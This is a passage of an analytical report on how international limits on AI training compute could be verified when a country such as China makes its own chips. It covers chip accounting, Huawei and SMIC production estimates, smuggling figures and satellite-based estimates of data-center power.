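# Verifying AI compute limits by observing data centers when a country makes its own chips

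## Compute limits and how counting chips would verify them

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on compute, the computing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The ceiling can apply to the size of a single training run, or to the amount of compute that a party may hold or use without monitoring. Researchers have drafted several international agreements around such a ceiling, but no international compute limit is in force. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China, but they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

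Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They focus on limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, but the operations used in training are fairly easy to define and measure. According to MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier report on verification, training compute is a useful though imperfect proxy for capability, because the most capable models tend to have the largest training runs. Such runs also need thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which outsiders may be able to count.

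A party to such an agreement might gain a lot by cheating unnoticed, so each would want to check the others. Chip accounting tracks chips from the factory to the data center and compares the total with what each party has declared. Site observation looks for data centers and measures them by their buildings, cooling and power supply and, if the host consents, by what is inside. Most proposals rely mainly on chip accounting, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect to be the more reliable.

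### Units, and the size of the proposed limits

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, and chip speed in FLOP per second. To add up different kinds of chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a data-center chip made by the American company Nvidia. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

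A data center's IT power is the electrical power, in megawatts (MW), that reaches the computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW, or one kilowatt each. The conversion is rough and suits chips about as efficient as the H100. As hardware improves, the same computing needs a smaller building and fewer megawatts.

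Koopmanschap and Barten also collected the limits in four published proposals, which differ by up to a factor of 1,000. The MIRI draft treaty is the strictest and would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would pause everything above 10^25. The loosest limit, 10^27, appears in both Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues.

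| Proposal | Ban on training above | License or monitoring above | Ceiling on speed or cluster size | Chips that reach the ban in 100 days | IT power of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | about 120 | 0.12 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | about 1,200 | 1.2 MW |
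| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) | about 120,000 | 120 MW |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100-equivalents) | about 120,000 | 120 MW |

The last two columns are calculated from a figure in the draft treaty's commentary, that sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate a 10 MW site passes 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day and 10^25 in about twelve days, but needs more than three years for 10^27. How hard verification is therefore depends largely on the limit chosen. Every method of observation has a size, in megawatts or H100-equivalents, below which it no longer finds data centers reliably. For satellite searches that size may be around 10 MW. A violator who wanted to exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP quickly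 would need a site well above that size, but a cluster that fits in a few shipping containers would be enough to exceed a limit of 10^24.

Better algorithms and distributed training both push the relevant size down over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the FLOP needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If it continued, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to drop to about 10^26 within two years to keep out the same models. In distributed training, several data centers work on one model at once. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state determined to cheat would spread a run over many small or medium clusters of, say, 5,000 chips, because an agreement would make large sites conspicuous.

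These pressures partly explain why some proposals start with a low cap. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train ChatGPT at the time. The draft treaty keeps that cap, although companies had by then trained models above it, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The cap is this low because nobody knows at what scale danger begins and because it leaves a margin for algorithmic progress.

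### Following a chip from design to register

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave an early and fairly complete account of how chip accounting would work. Inspectors would examine a random sample of a party's chips for traces of forbidden training. The sample proves little if the owner has a second stock of chips in another building, so inspectors would first need a directory of every relevant chip and its owner. They would have to start compiling it at the factory.

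Chip design comes first because the agreement has to define which chips count. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Scher and colleagues think current AI chips are easy to tell from others, such as smartphone chips, because they have large memories and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. If the agreement also relies on features built into the chip, such as one that reports its location, the parties may want to evaluate each other's designs and test finished chips for back doors.

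Counting begins at the fab, the factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. In 2023, Shavit found fewer than two dozen fabs in the world that could produce chips at 14 nanometers or finer, the range that suits efficient training chips. Shavit suggested continuous video monitoring of key machines, modeled on the oversight of nuclear fuel production. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The draft treaty would require monitoring of both kinds of factory, which would let inspectors check one count against the other. A party that reported few processors but used many memory stacks would have to explain the discrepancy.

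The wafers then go to plants that cut them up, test the pieces and package processor and memory together as one unit. Shavit thought this stage would be harder to watch than the fabs because more companies do such work, so he proposed a chain of custody. Each holder would sign for the wafers or chips it receives, and the last holder would be responsible for any that go missing. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC dominates the packaging technique used for the most advanced AI chips, with no alternative at comparable scale or yield.

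Chips are easiest to smuggle during shipment. Under the draft treaty, a party would announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval from a joint technical body, whose inspectors could watch the move. For a transfer across a border, the sender and recipient would also agree on the route and confirm receipt. Installed chips would be recorded in a register. Within 120 days of the start of the agreement, each party would locate all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, bring them into declared sites (data centers it has reported under the agreement) and list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers. It would update the list every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so a party could not explain a missing chip just by claiming it had broken.

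Inspectors can then visit the declared sites and look for a random sample of the chips that should be there. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and perimeter controls if visits were too infrequent to catch chips being removed between them. These measures require a great deal of access but no new technology.

In the end the method is a balance sheet:

*unaccounted chips = (stock at the start + chips made since + imports) − (declared chips + exports + certified destruction)*

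An error in any term carries over into the result. The opening stock is a known weakness because, when Scher and Thiergart wrote, the world already held millions of AI chips with no central record of them. The second term, production, matters more when a country makes its own chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a country makes a million H100-equivalents in a year and outsiders can estimate its output to within 10 percent. Even if every declared chip were in its place, the country might hold 100,000 more than anyone outside knows of. That is about 100 MW of computing, enough to reach even the loosest of the four limits in about four months.

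### Why a few firms make the count feasible

Chip accounting looks practical today because few companies can make the parts. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants support. Three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, produce high-bandwidth memory. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns.

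Because of this concentration, inspectors have few places to watch, and the parties can stop production at a handful of sites if tracking fails. Koopmanschap and Barten treat that option as the last resort that makes the scheme sufficient "as of today". Concentration also makes new chipmakers easier to detect. Shavit's framework assumes that countries can detect each other's new fabs, for example by following sales of lithography equipment.

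All of these companies have their headquarters in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands or the United States. As long as China buys its best chips from abroad, other governments can build much of the record of what it owns from their own companies' books, without asking China for information. The proposals tend to take this advantage for granted, but it would not apply to chips that a Chinese company designs, fabricates, packages and installs inside China.

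### Three tasks, and what each method needs from the other side

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory derive three tasks from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control.

Verifying a compute limit involves three tasks. The first is to keep monitored chips within the rules. On-site inspectors and cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared workloads would all help, and if doubts remain, the operator can switch the machines off. The second is to bring every new chip under monitoring, which is the purpose of chip accounting. The third is to find chips that already exist at undeclared sites.

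They judge that the first two tasks still work well as the limit falls, since inspectors follow each chip individually whatever the size of the cluster. Finding hidden chips becomes unworkable first, because a small data center looks like any other commercial building. Even in the large stock of AI chips, the research group Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of 20.2 million to a company, and knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it.

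The third task also depends on the second. If the second works completely, the third has to be done only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach a hidden site afterwards. If some chips leak, the third task becomes permanent. Koopmanschap and Barten think a serious leak is unlikely in the coming years because a covert fab for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build. Their argument holds for covert fabs, but a country with its own chip industry could instead understate the output of a known fab. Their analysis assumes that each state's domestic controls work as described, and they say they did not model how the United States and China would check each other's controls.

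How a verifier could check depends on what the other side permits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods on that basis.

- *Unilateral methods* need no permission from the suspected state. Arms-control treaties call them national technical means; the term chiefly brings satellites to mind, but Wasil and colleagues stretch it to cover whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence as well as remote sensing.
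- *Access-dependent methods* are inspections of data centers, of chip factories and of AI developers. They include the challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site that one party suspects and the other has not declared.
- *Hardware-dependent methods* rely on the chips themselves to report where they are or what they are doing, and so need the cooperation of the manufacturers.

Domestic production affects the three classes unequally. Customs records lose much of their value, and Wasil and colleagues name local manufacture as the way to evade them. Hardware-dependent methods already needed more development. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take at least two years before a chip could securely prove its location, for instance by timing its replies to servers around the world, because a capable state might extract the secret key that identifies the chip and have another machine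 answer in its place. If the manufacturer answers to the government under suspicion, the verifier must also rule out a back door installed at the factory. Inspecting fabs would restore the chip count directly, but only with the consent of the country being inspected. Under the draft treaty, AI chip production must halt where monitoring is not feasible, so the country would have to either accept inspection or stop producing AI chips. A government that had spent years building an industry to escape foreign control over its chip supply might well find either choice hard to accept.

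Scher and colleagues consider the scheme feasible overall but acknowledge China's emerging domestic supply chain as a caveat. Scher and Thiergart likewise say the value of supply-chain tracking depends on whether other routes to production become viable. Domestic production first weakens the second task, bringing new chips under monitoring. Verifiers must then rely more on the third, finding undeclared sites, which was already the weakest of the three. Evidence from the buildings, cooling and electricity where chips end up and, with permission, from the rooms themselves could replace the missing production records. How precise that evidence must be depends on how many chips a country can make without outsiders knowing the number.

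## Estimates of chip production and stocks once a country makes its own

China already makes enough AI chips to test how well outsiders can count them. Its leading AI chip designer is Huawei, which sells its chips under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates in a 2026 analysis that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. An Ascend is weaker than an H100, so the 2026 output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 88 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

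Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from 300,000 a year earlier, according to *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*, an article in the Vietnamese regional newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. The article doesn't make clear where the count comes from. By the same figures, Huawei had 28 percent of the Chinese market and Nvidia had 34 percent. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has since claimed that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China, but he gave no sales figures, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

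Huawei has also moved its plans forward. On September 17, 2026, it announced two chips, the Ascend 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Peddie (2026) writes that the training version will arrive three quarters early and that Huawei admitted it cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

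### How much of an Ascend chip is Chinese

Until recently many of these chips were Chinese mainly in design and assembly. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found processor dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) from Taiwan's TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained the dies through front companies, in breach of American export controls, and Blablová and Rahman (2025) estimate in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that it got more than two million of them. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign memory in the last months of 2024, just before controls on memory took effect.

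Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of this stockpile in 2026. Its estimate for the year divides the chips by the memory they need:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign stockpile and stacks smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | high-bandwidth memory from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
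| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About two-thirds of the year's chips could therefore use Chinese memory. Most of these use the slower kind, which is similar to the memory in phones and laptops. That weakens the draft treaty's cross-check of processors against high-bandwidth memory, because half of Huawei's 2026 chips would not appear in the memory count.

The supply of faster Chinese memory is growing quickly. Epoch AI uses estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to this memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei could make chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s a year by 2028. A much rougher and deliberately optimistic calculation for 2030 gives 12 to 18 million.

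Dependence on foreign lithography machines is harder to end. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, prints its finest circuits with an older generation of machines because export controls keep ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of the country. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype of such a machine. According to Semafor's summary of the report, *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), former ASML engineers worked on the prototype under false names, used parts from older ASML machines and aim to produce working chips by 2028. Epoch AI does not expect anything usable until after 2030.

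If the machine works, outsiders will lose a source of information as well as a means of pressure. Shavit's assumption that sales of lithography equipment would reveal a new fab will no longer hold, because a machine that China builds for itself will not appear in ASML's accounts.

### The gap with Nvidia and what it leaves out

Analysts disagree about how much this production amounts to. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. He compared the two companies' published plans and found that Nvidia's best chip would go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times by late 2027. He calculated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, their total computing power would be about 4 percent of that of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI puts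 the share for 2026 at less than 4 percent.

The case for progress is that China's industry is changing fast. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast by mid-2025, although they too expected China to stay at least a generation behind. SMIC reported record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. The newspaper, which is owned by the Chinese state, quotes an industry analyst in Beijing who thinks the gap with the frontier is no longer wide.

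Chinese developers have also had mixed results training models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on them and gave up, even with Huawei's engineers on site. By June 2026, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had presented a model, GLM-5.2, trained entirely on Ascend chips, according to Xataka's *La startup china de IA que lanzó el sorprendente modelo GLM-5.2*.

Most of this debate is about who is ahead, which has little bearing on whether a compute limit would hold, because a limit is an absolute quantity. A party would need about 120,000 H100-equivalents to pass 10^27 FLOP, the threshold in the loosest proposed ban, in 100 days. McGuire and Epoch AI may well be right that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia this decade, but Huawei's 2026 output is still seven times what a violator would need.

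On July 20, 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Z.ai had also finished a 1-gigawatt (1,000 MW) data center that uses only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* relays the report and adds that Z.ai has built or operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, also cites people familiar with the matter and says the company did not immediately comment.

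A gigawatt of power capacity is weak evidence of how many chips are installed. Xataka mentions at least 10,000, which would draw only about 1 percent of the site's power. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a full gigawatt would support about a million, more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Xataka concludes that China can build data centers faster than it can make chips to fill them. If so, estimates of the chip stock based on buildings alone would be too high.

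China's domestic chips make sites slightly easier to find because they need more electricity and cooling for the same amount of computing. Based on the specifications that Blablová and Rahman list, the Ascend 910C performs about a fifth fewer operations per unit of energy than Nvidia's H100 and about half as many as the newer B200.

### What outsiders lose when the seller is Chinese

While China imported its chips, much of the evidence about them came from the sellers. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market after American rules barred its better ones. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s. This estimate required little guesswork because Nvidia is a listed company and sold the H20 essentially only in China. ChinaTalk considers legal imports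 the most certain part of its count for this reason.

Sellers can also check on their customers. Epoch AI's research on smuggling mentions a $120 million order that was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff. In a larger case, journalists reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This comparison, which is chip accounting for a single customer, left about 50,000 processors unexplained. Epoch AI considers it uncertain how many of these, if any, reached China. Without Nvidia's records, outsiders would not have known about the discrepancy.

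Huawei could keep equally good records, but it answers to the government whose compliance is in question. Also, a chip shipped from a factory in Shanghai to a data center elsewhere in China doesn't cross a border, so no customs office records its type or value.

When a country makes its own chips, foreign governments lose authority over production as well as information about it. In April 2025 the US government required a license for the H20, and sales stopped. When evidence emerged that TSMC's dies were ending up in Huawei's chips, TSMC halted shipments to the company that had ordered them and reported the matter to the authorities, who could fine TSMC more than $1 billion. The American and Taiwanese governments have no such power over SMIC. Outside governments can withhold machines and memory from it, but they cannot make it show its records or halt a production line unless China agrees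 to monitoring.

### What remains visible, and the numbers that do not

Outsiders still have some evidence of production, because fabs are large and take years to build and equip, and SMIC publishes quarterly results. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC earned 90.8 percent of its revenue in China and ran its plants close to full capacity. Xataka puts the utilization of SMIC's 7-nanometer-class lines, the most advanced in stable production, above 93 percent. A company with full factories can increase output only by improving its yield or adding machines and buildings, and outsiders might notice new machines or buildings. SMIC's revenue figures are less useful for estimating AI chip production because they combine AI chips with many other products.

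Foreign toolmakers' accounts also give clues about a country's chipmaking. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond dies together, earned about 27 percent of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter. Epoch AI reads this as a noisy sign of Huawei's plans to stack dies. But the company whose machines matter most for that technique is private and publishes no accounts, and China's Naura presented a competing machine in March 2026. As domestic tools replace foreign ones, fewer purchases will appear in foreign companies' accounts.

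Purchases of parts also provide evidence. To estimate memory smuggling, Epoch AI took the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of supplying China, treated any revenue above the usual level as smuggled memory, and converted it to gigabytes at an assumed $15 each. It calls the result highly speculative. Examining finished chips is more reliable, but it doesn't show how many were made. Teardowns show who made a chip's parts, and photographs can help identify them. Epoch AI had inferred that the 950PR didn't use high-bandwidth memory, because the chip's memory bandwidth was low and China was short of that kind of memory, and a purported photograph of the chip supported this.

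For that, an outsider would have to fill in a calculation like this one:

*finished chips = wafer starts × dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work ÷ dies per chip*

Analysts can work out the number of dies per wafer from the size of the die. Wafer starts (the number of wafers that enter production) and yield (the shares of wafers and dies that turn out usable) are internal factory figures. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman cited reports that SMIC's yield at 7 nanometers was below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

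Small errors in estimating yield lead to large errors in estimating the number of chips. At a given defect density, the share of dies that work falls exponentially with die area. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 percent of Huawei's phone processors work at 137 square millimeters, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would. An Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters, and by the same rule 35 percent of dies that size would work. That share would be about 23 percent if the phone processor's yield were 60 percent, and 52 percent if it were 80 percent. So even if an analyst knew the exact number of wafers, and the phone processor's yield to within ten percentage points, the highest estimate of the number of AI chips would be more than twice the lowest.

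Timing also makes output hard to estimate. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the published estimates of its capacity only at the end of each year, and that a chip takes five months to finish after its wafer is started. Together, these assumptions cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output using Chinese high-bandwidth memory by three quarters.

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of about four. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire doubled the highest public estimate to get an extreme case of 800,000. Epoch AI now uses that number as its estimate of what Huawei made, and Xataka reports shipments of about 812,000. Some of the gap may be ordinary forecasting error, and the figures may not all count the same products or treat Taiwanese dies the same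 way. Still, if all the chips were 910Cs, at about 0.77 H100-equivalents each, the gap between the lowest and highest figures would be roughly 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 47 sites of 10,000 each.

The customers are just as hard to identify from outside. Even for Z.ai's gigawatt site, public reports do not name the chip supplier, and Xataka only infers that it is Huawei. The site's location was not public either, according to *중국 AI 기업 즈푸, 자국산 반도체로 데이터센터 완공*, the South Korean broadcaster SBS's account of the Bloomberg report.

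### Three ways to estimate a national stock

To estimate how many chips a country has, rather than how many it makes, researchers have traced chips to their owners, modeled the black market, and added up or deduced the total.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million "chips" worldwide to specific companies, but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 percent of the global stock, which implies about 22 million. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and the rest to other owners, some of them unknown.

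The Chinese figure probably leaves out smuggled chips, because it closely matches the total that Epoch AI implies elsewhere for legal imports and domestic production. A smuggled chip may well be counted under the front company that bought it, because tracing assumes that the buyer on record still has the chip, and smugglers hide the fact that it has moved.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many thousands of times and records the spread of the results. Epoch AI ran the simulation on two kinds of evidence.

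The first kind of evidence concerns diversion, the point where chips leave the legal trade. Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, most of them not yet proven in court, and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then scaled up this total to account for undiscovered cases. It assumed that about a quarter of cases come to light, a figure influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent. The result is about 530,000. The second kind of evidence concerns resale inside China, where trading in these chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000) and added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. This gives about 700,000.

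The two results overlap, which is somewhat reassuring. Epoch AI then averaged the random draws from both, which it acknowledges narrows the range and raises the central estimate. Both estimates rely partly on the same chips and press reports, so the true uncertainty may be wider than the published range.

ChinaTalk set out to count everything China can use, from four sources:

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | High end divided by low end |
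|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | 7.0 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 3.0 |

ChinaTalk's estimate for China totals 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. More than a third of the total is rented chips in other countries, which would matter less to a verifier in China because the host countries could count and inspect them. That leaves about 1.8 million inside China, close to the 2 million implied by Epoch AI's remark that smuggled chips are roughly a third of the Chinese total.

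ChinaTalk and Epoch AI disagree more about smuggling, which they estimate at 452,000 and 660,000 H100-equivalents respectively. Their counts of physical chips are closer, at 378,000 and 466,000, but Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newest and fastest models. Both estimates are also sensitive to news. ChinaTalk's simulation gave 240,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 before prosecutors accused employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting chips worth $2.5 billion, and 312,000 afterwards.

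In a companion ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino worked from demand, estimating how much compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. He also arrived at roughly 2.8 million, and according to ChinaTalk, the two writers compared notes only after they had finished. The agreement supports the total, but a demand estimate covers only the compute that known models and customers require, so it would miss chips used for a secret training run.

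The supply-side counts are also not fully independent. ChinaTalk took its Huawei unit numbers from Epoch AI and its 2024 smuggling figure from the Center for a New American Security, whose method Epoch AI's resale model also follows. An error in either shared input would affect both totals. ChinaTalk is confident of its number only to within an order of magnitude.

The most surprising result in the table is that the range is proportionally narrower for domestic chips than for smuggled ones. ChinaTalk explains that several Chinese designers publish sales figures, and that others preparing to go public will have to do the same. However, these companies have had no treaty to evade and some reason to impress investors. A government that wanted to understate production under an agreement could stop the disclosures, leaving outsiders with only the yield calculation.

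### Working the balance

Chip counts were uncertain even while China depended on imports. Estimates of smuggled chips range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill between 29 and 160 sites of 10,000 each. The uncertainty was this large even though American companies had designed all of these chips and friendly governments had full authority over the places where they were made. The range would shrink if China declared the chips when it joined an agreement. If China declared none, outsiders would still not know where in that range the true number lay.

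To see what domestic production adds, one can fill in the balance sheet of chip accounting for a single year. Suppose an agreement had taken the end of 2025 as its opening date and inspectors wanted to check China's declaration a year later. In millions of H100-equivalents, the published estimates give these limits:

| Term | Low | High | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock inside China | 1.15 | 3.02 | 1.87 |
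| Huawei's production in 2026 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 0.63 |
| Nvidia chips shipped to China, first half of 2026 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Retirements | −0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Stock before subtracting declared chips | 1.83 | 4.97 | 3.14 |

The opening stock is the sum of ChinaTalk's ranges for legal, domestic and smuggled chips. The limits for production are McGuire's two scenarios for 2026, one million and two million chips, and Epoch AI's 0.88 million lies between them. The import row uses the 678,000 Nvidia chips reported by Báo Hà Tĩnh, which does not name the models. They would add 0.10 million H100-equivalents if all were H20s and 0.68 million if all were H200s, which match the H100 in arithmetic, so the count is of little use without the types. Retirements are guessed at zero to 5 percent of the opening stock, because ChinaTalk does not deduct burnt-out chips.

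If China then declared 3 million H100-equivalents, the declaration could be complete or could leave out nearly 2 million, enough for about 200 sites with 10,000 each. This range exaggerates the likely spread, since all the errors would have to fall on the same side. But the table omits the other Chinese chip designers, imports in the second half of the year and any chips smuggled in 2026.

More than half of the width of the range comes from uncertainty about the opening stock, and most of that comes from smuggling. The error in the opening stock would not grow after the agreement began, and a thorough search at the start could reduce it. Production adds new error every year. If each year's range were as wide as the one for 2026, three years of production would add as much uncertainty as the entire opening stock.

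The uncertainty would also grow with the industry. ChinaTalk's range for domestic chips is about 60 percent as wide as its central estimate. Huawei might make a million H100-equivalents in 2028. At the same proportion, 600,000 of them would be in doubt for that year alone, enough to fill 60 sites of 10,000 each. In the optimistic scenario for 2030, at least 7 million would be in doubt, enough for 700 such sites.

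## Measuring known data centers from satellite images

Chips that outsiders cannot count at the factory still need a building, electricity and cooling. Once analysts know where a data center is, they can measure its equipment in satellite images and estimate the computing capacity inside. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the sites it has analyzed this way hold about 45 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent. Most of these sites are in the United States, where companies file permits that analysts can compare with the images. Elsewhere such documents are often missing, so the estimates depend more on the images.

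### From cleared land to megawatts

Epoch AI dates construction with images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission. These images are free and frequent, but each pixel is ten meters on a side, which is enough to see when builders clear the land or finish a roof but not to identify equipment. To identify equipment, Epoch AI buys images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus, with pixels 30 centimeters or less on a side. These cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each, so analysts have fewer of them, and the date a building began operating is often uncertain by weeks or months.

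The sharp images first show whether a large building is a data center. A warehouse of the same size usually has only trucks and loading areas around it, while an AI data center has cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects it to the grid. In China, substations are often indoors and can be identified only by the cables leading out of the building.

Cooling is a good guide to size because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the heat has to leave the building. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans. At Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that serves OpenAI, each chiller has 24. Cooling towers, which evaporate water, have fewer fans, each several meters wide. Epoch AI fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and uses them to estimate a unit's capacity from its type, its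 floor area, and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

*IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates the whole facility's power, including cooling, by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

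The specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be twice or half the model's figure. The heat a fan removes depends on how much air it moves and how much that air warms up, and an image shows neither. Designers also have a reason to run fans slowly. Electronics Cooling's *Condenser Array Design for High-Density Data Centers* (2026) explains that the power a fan needs rises with the cube of the air's velocity. Halving the velocity cuts the power to an eighth, so an efficient array tends to have many large fans turning slowly.

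In practice Epoch AI has found smaller errors. In the two cases where it learned the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another figure to compare, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. These checks are not fully independent, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same data. A further analysis found that 80 percent of its IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 100 MW, the true value would usually be between about 70 and 140 MW.

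Analysts make larger mistakes when they misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

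Epoch AI expects designs like Amazon's to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack. But new cooling technology may still make data centers harder to measure. SlashGear's *Nvidia's New Data Centers Run Way Hotter Than You'd Expect* describes a system in which coolant enters the rack at 45°C and leaves at 55°C. Unless the climate is too hot, coolant that warm can shed its heat through a passive radiator, so the site might not need chillers or cooling towers. The radiator would still be outdoors, but analysts would need a new model to measure it because the current one relies on fans.

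Analysts compare several kinds of evidence when they can. Epoch AI estimated the power of each building at Abilene from six sources, including the cooling, the chips and the company's own reports. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, counting cooling and losses, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### From megawatts to chips

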